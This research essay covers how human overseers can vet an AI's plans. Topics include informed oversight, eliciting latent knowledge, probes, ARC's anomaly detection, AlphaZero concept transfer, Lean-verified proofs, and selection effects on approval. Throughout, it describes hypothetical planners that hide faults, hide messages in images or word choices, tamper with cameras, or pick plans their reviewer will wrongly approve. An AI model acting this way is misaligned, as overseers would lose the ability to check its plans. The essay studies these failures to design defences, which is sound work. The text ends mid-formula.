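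Suppose an AI writes a plan to cut a hospital's running costs. It schedules updates to the paging system for 2 a.m., when staff send the fewest messages, and moves the night cardiologist from a desk on the ward to an on-call room in another building. The AI describes both steps with complete accuracy, and each is easy to follow and has a good reason. But the updates take ten minutes, during which nobody can page the cardiologist. A reviewer could understand both steps and still approve the plan, because the danger comes from combining them.

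The AI's reasoning may not mention the danger either, since the danger doesn't affect the savings. A higher monitorability score wouldn't offer much reassurance if it came from tests of whether readers can find signs of misbehaviour, because this AI hasn't misbehaved and its reasoning contains no such signs.

Readable steps let people add what they know to the plan, unless the plan depends on concepts they don't know. A night nurse who reads "update the paging system at 2 a.m." may well ask how she would reach the cardiologist during the update. The hospital's finance director probably wouldn't, so it matters who reads the plan before someone approves it.

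## Whether the overseer knows what the planner knows

Choosing the right reader helps when somebody at the hospital has the missing knowledge, but sometimes only the AI has it. Suppose an AI learns from shipping records that the cheapest supplier of surgical gloves is probably about to go bankrupt, and recommends that supplier anyway. If nobody asked it to consider reliability, it may not mention the risk, and no one could guess it from the recommendation.

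In informed oversight, the reviewer can find out everything the AI knows about how good its proposal is. Paul Christiano described the problem of achieving this in 2016, and Taylor et al. (2016) made it one of eight topics in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano was mainly concerned with training, in which an overseer scores an AI's proposals and the AI learns to make proposals that score well. An operator who vets plans has the same difficulty, because approving or rejecting a plan amounts to giving it one of two scores.

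### When a score is good enough

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a planner, A, and an overseer, B. A makes a proposal y, whose true value by B's standards is U(y). B can't measure U(y) directly, so B gives y a score, B(y), which A receives as its reward. B wants A to maximize U(y), but the reward only encourages A to maximize B(y).

The two goals coincide if B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) from A's point of view, which means that A can't predict whether the score is too high or too low. If E stands for A's expectation given everything it knows, this requires

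E[B(y)] = E[U(y)]

for every proposal y that A could make. B can still make large mistakes, as long as A can't foresee them.

Suppose a manager scores the cheap glove supplier 7 and a more expensive one 6. If the AI doesn't know which way her scores are wrong, it also expects the true values to be 7 and 6, so it expects the supplier with the higher score to be better. But if it knows about the likely bankruptcy and she doesn't, it may expect the cheap supplier to be worth only 2. An AI that maximises her score will still recommend that supplier.

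In Arbital's version, the overseer B is smarter than the planner A, but B can still fail to know what A knows because A may have had thoughts that B did not. For example, someone who hides a key in a library book knows which book it is in, but a much smarter person who arrives later may have to open every book to find it. An operator reviewing the plans of a highly capable AI is worse off than B, since she lacks the AI's information and may not be smarter than the AI.

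### Four proposals that B can't check

A Sudoku puzzle with few starting digits can have many solutions. Suppose B wants A to fill in some of the empty squares with digits that together fit at least one solution. A solves the whole puzzle and gives B some of the digits. B can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which neither confirms A's digits nor rules them out. B could treat A's digits as extra clues and start again, but on a very large grid this might be much harder than finding any solution to the original puzzle.

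Suppose B wants a picture of a cat with no hidden message in it. A could hide about 20,000 words in a picture of a million pixels by changing the brightness of each pixel very slightly, and encryption would make the changes look like random noise. B can't tell this picture from a clean one, so B has to score them equally, and A gets no extra reward for leaving the message out.

Arbital adds two examples that are easier to analyse. Both use a one-way function O, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 binary digits. Calculating the string is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it. Let x be any sequence of 100 binary digits (Arbital doesn't specify the length), and let 111x be x with three 1s in front. A string is "marked" if it equals O(111x) for some x.

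If B wants a marked string, A can choose an x and calculate O(111x). The result looks like any other string to B, who might have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ values of x to confirm that it is marked. At a trillion tries per second, that would take about 40 billion years. If B wants an unmarked string, A can generate one by tossing a coin 256 times, because almost no strings are marked. But B can't distinguish this string from a marked one that A made by tossing the coin 100 times to choose x.

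| B wants | What would prove the proposal good | What would prove it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku digits from a full solution | The full solution | Nothing short |
| A marked string | The x that produced it | Nothing short |
| A picture without a message | Nothing short | The message and how to extract it |
| An unmarked string | Nothing short | The x that produced it |

B can get a marked string by refusing any string that comes without its x. This gives A a good reason to supply x, which B can check almost instantly. The same policy works for the Sudoku. But if B wants an unmarked string and refuses every string that comes without proof, B will never get one, because an honest A has no proof to give.

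A commenter on Arbital who drew this distinction added that realistic proposals have many arguments on both sides, so the problem is how to get the planner to disclose the arguments against a proposal. Those arguments often contain the most useful facts for an operator. An operator could refuse the glove contract after reading one line about the likely bankruptcy, even though no short document could prove that the contract will cause no trouble.

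### Attempts to get the missing information

If B could follow A's thoughts, and not only see its proposal, B would notice A choosing an x and know that the string was marked. Arbital's objection is that B would then need to understand how A's mind works. A model's written reasoning gives only partial access to its thinking, since it can omit the real reasons.

Suppose an AI writes an essay and an overseer wants to know whether it copied from a book. A log of the books it opened while writing would help if it copied from one of them. But the log wouldn't show a passage the AI had memorised during training, because that passage would be stored somewhere in the model's billions of parameters.

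B could require A to generate the unmarked string's digits by a provably random method, such as coin tosses that B watches. Arbital doubts that this would help with very different problems. Almost any random string will do, but an operator who needs a plan for a hospital can't use one generated at random.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes rewarding A for the variety of its proposals as well as their scores. A would assign a probability to every possible proposal and earn the average score plus a bonus for spreading the probability widely. If λ sets the size of the bonus, A does best by giving each proposal a probability proportional to

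e^(B(y)/λ)

so proposals with equal scores are equally likely. A planner that achieved this would almost never produce a marked string, because fewer than one string in 10⁴⁶ is marked.

In a reply to the proposal, a commenter pointed out that bad plans could easily outnumber good ones. A good plan may need every step to be right, while a plan with one subtle fault can vary freely in its other steps. If 10 sound plans and 990 faulty ones all receive the top score, picking one of them uniformly at random gives a faulty plan 99% of the time.

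B also needs to measure the variety. Even if A makes only marked strings, it has 2¹⁰⁰ to choose from, so B will probably never see one twice. B can't recognise marked strings, so it can't tell that A is using only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. One suggested fix is for A to announce the probability of each digit before a random process selects it, so that anyone could calculate the variety. This may be too restrictive for complicated proposals, and the participants agreed that a more flexible version would fail for the strings.

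Christiano also considered adding a reward for explanations that tell the overseer something relevant. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, AI researcher William Saunders identified a problem with this reward when a good explanation would lower the plan's score. Suppose a faulty plan scores 8 if A hides the fault and 3 if A explains it, while a sound plan scores 7 and has nothing to explain.

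With a bonus of 4 for the explanation, A would earn only 7 by revealing the fault, so it hides the fault and earns 8. A bonus of 6 makes A reveal the fault, but the faulty plan then earns 9, which is still more than the sound plan earns. No bonus can make A prefer the sound plan, because hiding the fault always earns 8. The larger bonus still helps an operator, because she learns about the fault and can refuse the plan. But she may keep receiving plans with many faults for A to explain.

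### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment should be larger when it is less certain. The overseer needs only some chance of detecting a bad proposal, however small, and makes the penalty inversely proportional to that chance.

Saunders applies this to an AI that writes an essay using a library too large for B to search. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and B compares each essay with ten of them, chosen at random. B then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching an essay copied from one book. If copying earns 10 when undetected and costs 10,000 when detected, A's average reward for copying is

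0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01

so A does better to write an honest essay that earns anything above zero. In principle this method works even for the unmarked string. B could guess one value of x and impose a penalty more than 10³⁰ times the reward if the guess reproduced A's string.

The method suits cases where a short proof can show that a proposal is bad but not that it is good. It relies on A understanding a penalty it may never experience. Saunders also points out that A may not know whether its proposal is bad. An AI trying to avoid accidental copying might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer books resemble the blog post. It would also have reason to prefer proposals whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

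Unanticipated consequences are more of a problem for an earlier assumption, that B can define a set of possible checks including at least one that could expose the fault. The library provides such a set because any copied book is on its shelves. A hospital manager who doesn't know what could go wrong has no equivalent list, and if none of her checks could reveal the harm, no penalty will deter it.

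### Refusing whatever the overseer doesn't understand

An operator could avoid all these schemes by refusing any plan she doesn't understand, but she would also reject some good ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. The operator could make an exception for methods with a good record, but the AI might know that their past results only looked good.

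The rule also fails for the glove contract, which is easy to understand. She would approve it without realising that she lacked the most important fact. Refusal is still a sensible default when a plan is obscure and irreversible and the decision can wait.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano returned to much the same problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research organisation he founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, and an AI chooses how to operate the devices. For each possible sequence of actions, a part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they judge the forecast video instead.

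Some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video appears to show the diamond safe. The predictor must have taken the swap or tampering into account to forecast that video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report such facts, which it has in some sense worked out but which don't appear in its forecast.

If the AI answered honestly, people could ask whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and refuse the plan if the answer was no, without knowing how the theft worked. This is promising for unanticipated consequences because one question about a result covers causes nobody has imagined. A hospital manager could ask whether more patients would die under a plan without having to imagine how it might kill them. She would still need to ask about deaths, though. Christiano and colleagues also limited the problem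 to straightforward questions of fact, leaving aside difficult questions about what people value.

Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than their own security system could defeat them. They also considered avoiding AI systems that choose plans people can't understand, but feared such systems might work so well that somebody would build them anyway.

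### What is true and what a person would believe

The obvious approach is to add a second component, the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Its designers train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer, then hope it stays honest in harder cases.

Two different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's conclusions about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

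| What happens to the diamond | Human simulator: is it still there? | Direct translator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after secretly faking the video | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last case, where people can't supply the right answer for training. If people occasionally mislabel the simpler cases, training may even favour the human simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistakes.

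Christiano and colleagues looked for a better method through a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a possible situation where it would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator uses number 9. An observer might check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing was wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would give the wrong answer and lose points in training.

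But a reporter could imitate a more thorough person who checked all 100 weaknesses. It would pass the training and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

Another proposal penalises a reporter for relying on the finished video, since a direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has established where the diamond is. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and later steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, possibly before it has established whether the theft will happen. A reporter could therefore avoid the penalty by answering "yes" at that point, whether or not the diamond is later stolen.

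The breaker wins by describing a single coherent situation, even an unlikely one, where a method fails, so these counterexamples don't show the methods would fail on most real models. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared a method that worked on AI systems of human ability might stop working soon afterward, leaving little time to replace it.

### Prizes for a solution

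In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so the prizes don't mean that anyone solved the problem.

Some entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for varied answers. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another but the videos are identical, a human simulator gives the same answer twice, while a direct translator gives two different answers. But a dishonest reporter can also produce variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video.

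More promising proposals would reward the reporter for answers that are useful to a second AI, on the theory that random stories wouldn't help it. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, much as A could hide a message in the cat picture. ARC thought limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent would make this harder, but it could still imagine cases where the reporter hid information in its claims about things the camera didn't show.

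Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, proposed requiring similar answers in similar situations. For example, a thief might raise a false screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report the theft nine times and then say that the diamond was safe, so designers could penalise that jump. But it is difficult to decide which situations are similar. An AI might store its beliefs as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence greatly changes what it describes while barely changing the text.

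Christiano had given about a 50% chance that a method could work in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The competition didn't settle whether one could, since ARC found counterexamples to particular methods but never proved that every method must fail.

### Reading knowledge from inside a model

Researchers can study the problem without first finding a method that works in every case. The most common approach is some version of asking the model what it thinks, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models. To check an answer they don't trust, researchers can look at the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a question.

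*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) looks for patterns in these activations that indicate the truth even when the model's answer is false. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations produced by statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to new statements. For the glove supplier, a probe might show that the model treats "this company will deliver next year" as false, even though it recommends the company.

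A probe can fail in the same way as a reporter. If people believe every true statement in its training data, it may learn to detect what people would believe rather than what is true. Christiano and colleagues worried that researchers might find the part of the model that represents "a person thinks there is a diamond". They expected the hardest cases to be those where a human concept corresponds to a very complicated pattern inside the model, because researchers could then find many patterns that seemed to fit.

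Researchers can test a probe on questions much harder than those it was trained on, if they know the answers. These tests are good evidence about errors that a person could in principle discover, but weaker evidence about the cases that matter most for informed oversight, where the AI knows something that nobody can check.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They reasoned that a faulty reporter would most likely repeat what a person would believe, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even when the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

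An operator could use the same rule for side effects, but it would produce some false alarms. If ten reporters each raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless plans, independently of one another, about 40% of harmless plans would trigger at least one. That rate would be tolerable for a few major decisions but exhausting for routine ones.

### ARC's research in 2026

By August 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a broader plan, which one of its researchers describes in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC hopes to record the structures that form inside a model during training and use them to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

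Watching the training matters because someone might be able to scramble a finished network so thoroughly that inspecting its internal numbers would reveal nothing beyond its answers. If so, B would need to see how A was trained as well as inspect the finished network.

ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they never rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 of them do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate might start at 50%, based on an argument about numbers in general, and correct only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which moves the estimate by about two millionths of a percentage point.

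The same caution makes sense for an AI's plans. A thousand harmless plans are weak evidence that the next one is harmless if the AI can tell which harms its reviewers would notice.

One of ARC's main successes with this approach is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network. On average across networks with random settings, it is more efficient than sampling. Trained models are harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack, and the researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem involving such structure.

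Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the plan closest to the diamond problem. It would identify cases where an output looked good for the wrong reasons. The researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical claim and that the work is mostly "on the back burner", though some colleagues remain optimistic.

The researcher also considers it a real technical problem to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. ARC has spent little time on this problem recently, and he expects it will be years before ARC can test its methods for training a model to make the world good.

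## Plans built on concepts the reviewer does not have

An AI could tell its operator everything it knows about a plan and still fail to inform her if its reasons depend on concepts she doesn't have. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime after dissecting corpses. The instruction was easy to follow, but nobody could properly explain why it should work because medicine had no accepted theory of germs. Deaths fell sharply within weeks, yet many doctors still rejected his account of the cause.

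### Long plans and unfamiliar ones

Some plans are hard to review only because they are long. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagines asking Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, why it recommends moving a pawn. The answer is a search tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position the program has scored. A beginner could follow any one sequence, because it contains only ordinary chess moves, but reading a billion of them at one second each would take about 32 years.

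A hundred readers could divide a long plan between them, and reading a small part of it is often enough to judge it. In chess, if every move except the AI's lets the opponent force checkmate in three, a reader needs to check only those few lines.

In Yudkowsky's other example, from 2012, an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. The sequence for a protein of 300 amino acids is 900 letters long and could fit on half a page, but reading it doesn't tell a person what shape the protein will fold into, and the protein's effects depend heavily on its shape. Programs such as AlphaFold have since become good at predicting many of these shapes, so an operator could now get a second forecast of the shape from software that someone else built for another purpose.

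The reader of the DNA sequence knows what a protein, a shape and a tumour are, and lacks only a way to work out the shape from the letters. The Vienna doctors all lacked the concept itself, so dividing the plan among a hundred of them wouldn't have helped.

Describing an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar word can make a plan harder to vet. Suppose a hospital's AI finds a group of patients who tend to return within a month of going home. No human category matches the group, so the AI's report calls them "frail". The manager pictures unsteady elderly people and approves a plan to send frail patients home with a walking frame and a weekly visit. But half the group are under forty and have good balance. The manager understood the word "frail" in its usual sense, which led her to approve a plan that doesn't suit these patients.

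An operator could require the AI to produce only plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky anticipated this proposal and answered it with a commenter's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction has come true. The reply was clear, but it did harm because the AI chose it for its effect on the reader, and requiring clarity doesn't prevent that.

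### Options a weaker planner can't list

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that an AI more capable than people in some domain will search options that people don't, so people can't foresee everything it might do. In chess, for example, about 30 legal moves at each turn give some 590 trillion ways to play the next ten turns, so a person ignores moves that break familiar rules of thumb, such as giving up the queen for weaker pieces. A stronger planner can find its best move among the moves the person ignored.

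A move that nobody would have listed in advance may still make sense once people see it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. But seeing one good move doesn't teach a person when to make another like it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) wrote in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people had yet to understand the general concept behind AlphaGo's move.

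### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The best evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human concepts from its internal activity. The overlap may shrink deeper inside such networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 85% accuracy in identifying human concepts in the early layers of a different program of grandmaster strength, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers.

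Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They found the concepts in four steps:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves.
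2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero chooses with lines it rejects. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the program's internal activations at the same point in a chosen and a rejected line. A candidate concept is a direction v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every point, with as few non-zero entries as possible. (The inequality runs the other way if the plan avoids something.)
3. Use positions that illustrate the candidate to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picks the right move in them. Keep the candidate if this helps the earlier version with new positions of the same kind.
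4. Keep only candidates that patterns from AlphaZero's games describe more accurately than patterns from human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2 in 100.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

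| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster. A grandmaster called another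 of AlphaZero's solutions a "very nice idea which is hard to spot."

Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, since it had only four participants. They also note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. No comparison group practised on other puzzles, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

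The grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with the program. An operator vetting a plan has to notice when the planner is wrong, and practice in agreeing with it could make her worse at that. A test of vetting would include positions where the program's move was a mistake and ask the players which moves to reject.

The teaching was also slow. World champions spent a long time on each puzzle, and most still missed more than half of the new ones. The method doesn't produce a written description of a concept either, so a player who has learned one may struggle to explain it to a committee.

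### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving machine concepts new names. People who had no word for "house" would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". With a new name, people are also more likely to remember that the concept is unfamiliar. When researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to forget that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. The hospital's AI made the same mistake when it used the familiar word "frail" for a concept of its own.

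The researchers add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and write prompts that contain it, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, so that the word makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Two small tests each used an invented word to convey a human concept to Google's Gemma model. In one, Gemma never met the requested length when the prompt used the word "ensure", but often did when the invented word replaced it. In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It normally chose 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. An invented word for variety raised its chances considerably.

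An operator needs the reverse, a word that conveys a machine's concept to her. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for answers that were "extremely" whatever the word meant, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give dangerous recipes. That response is informative because Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores. But the researchers didn't test whether people who had learned the word could predict Gemma's scores, and "good answer" is already close to a human concept.

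If the hospital's nameless group had an invented name, the manager could ask to see twenty patients in the group and twenty outside it, or ask for a plan that ignored the group. The invented name would be better than "frail", but she still might not work out what the twenty patients in the group had in common. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and they expect machines with superhuman abilities to widen the gap between the two.

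### Proofs that nobody has to understand

A computer can check a proof that no person understands. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author of a proof writes every step in a form that software can test. The reader has to trust the software and understand the theorem's statement, but doesn't need to understand the concepts that connect the steps.

Some parts of a hospital plan could be handled this way. For the plan that left the night cardiologist unreachable during a software update, the manager could have demanded a proof that staff could reach a cardiologist at every minute of the night. The AI couldn't have supplied one, so she could have refused the plan without understanding the schedule. This works only if she thinks to demand that guarantee and the formal description of the hospital includes the updates.

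On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

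A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

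Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that he found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

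Several experts struggled to read the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Poor writing doesn't make a proof wrong. A theorem is equally secure whether the proof Lean accepts is unreadable or elegant, and a readable proof that nobody has formalised may still contain a sign error.

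Lean checks only what is in the Lean code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and published both a paper and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). At one point, OpenAI's paper relies on a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

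An operator could have the same problem. Suppose she reads a plan in English while a computer checks a formal version of it. If the two differ, she has approved a plan that nobody has verified. Someone who knows both English and the formal language has to compare the two versions, at least for the statements that matter to her.

When a proof isn't public, people can only trust those who have seen it. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that they want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it.

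### Plans that act on people and institutions

Software cannot check a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody can write down exact rules for how patients, nurses and ministers will behave. People can still try the plan and measure the results. Semmelweis's handwashing rule passed that kind of test decades before most doctors accepted germ theory, because anyone could count the deaths, which fell quickly.

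A successful trial in one place may be a poor guide to what happens when everyone adopts the plan. Suppose a hospital raises nurses' pay by 5%, recruits forty nurses from nearby hospitals, and shortens its waiting times. The trial has succeeded, but if every hospital in the country copies it, most will pay 5% more for the nurses they already had.

Risks can grow with scale too. If one hospital buys its surgical gloves from the cheapest supplier and the supplier goes bankrupt, the hospital can borrow gloves from its neighbours. If an AI has persuaded five hundred hospitals to use that supplier, they may have nobody to borrow from. A trial at one hospital would have shown the saving but not most of the risk.

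Economists know about both problems, so a good reviewer would ask about them. But an AI might base a plan on some regularity in how institutions behave that no person has noticed. Reviewers could expand the plan slowly, from one hospital to five and then to fifty, and watch for familiar kinds of harm such as deaths or debts. This precaution is sensible and doesn't require the missing concept. It works badly if the harm appears only past some threshold, or is of a kind nobody measures because nobody has a concept of it.

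### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2022

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that no AI output that people could check beforehand could safely accomplish a pivotal act, meaning an action big enough to prevent anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. This is a stronger claim than that people can't list an AI's options. He argued that if people can't already perform the act themselves, the AI must know something they don't, if only that a certain sequence of actions works, and so their own knowledge won't be enough to work out everything the actions would cause.

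Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verifying something is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. He also disagreed with the focus on a single decisive act. He expected AI systems to reduce the danger through many contributions, including alignment research that people could evaluate.

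The Lean proofs show that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't hold for every kind of output. The model found proofs that no mathematician knew, and people can be confident in the verified theorems without sharing its knowledge. But a theorem isn't a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2021 that a machine-readable proof would be a promising output if one could somehow save the world. His conclusion could still hold if every output powerful enough to change the world's situation must act on the world in ways that nobody can formalise.

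The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September partly supports Christiano. The model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Checking took far less time than solving when a machine did both. People also find it easier to check the proofs than to find them themselves, but they check much more slowly than the model writes. OpenAI's list of abstracts for the October manuscripts runs to about 40 pages, and one mathematician found even that overwhelming. An operator could therefore accept everything Christiano said about verification and still be unable to keep up with the model's output.

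Much of the verification in research and development also consists of trying things out. Chemists can make the protein from Yudkowsky's DNA example and determine its shape, then test it on cells, on animals and finally on a few patients. Each stage limits the harm if the AI was wrong. That experience supports Christiano well where an operator can test a plan in stages, but only weakly where she must approve the whole plan before any of it happens, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

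Yudkowsky is more convincing about large, irreversible plans that act on whole societies, since reviewers would have neither a formal checker nor a trial at the right scale. But he claimed that no checkable output could be enough, and he argued for this without surveying the possibilities. Christiano's alternative doesn't need any single output to be enough. An operator could ask an AI for a better way to detect tampered cameras, test it on systems she understands, and then ask for something else. Nobody knows whether enough of these smaller results would accumulate before someone built a dangerous AI and let it act without review.

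## Plans selected because people approve them

An AI can learn from an operator's past decisions which plans she tends to approve. If it then chooses plans she is likely to approve, she becomes less likely to catch a harmful one, even if she reviews each plan as carefully as before. Suppose a hospital manager wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If an AI chooses plans by their forecast waiting times and proposes a harmful one, she has a 99% chance of catching it. But if the AI considers 10,000 harmful plans and can predict her decision on each, it will find about a hundred that she would approve, and she may see only those. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive her and hasn't identified the plans as harmful.

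### How far the top-rated plan is overrated

The effect is easier to calculate if the manager gives ratings instead of saying yes or no. Let V be a plan's true value, meaning the rating she would give it if she understood all its consequences, and let X be her error. Her actual rating is

U = V + X

Suppose first that all the plans are equally good, and that her errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She is as likely to rate a plan too high as too low. But the plan with the highest rating is the one with the largest error, so it will usually turn out worse than she rated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its example of three equally good options, the top-rated one falls short of its rating by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

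The shortfall grows with the number of plans. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors:

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

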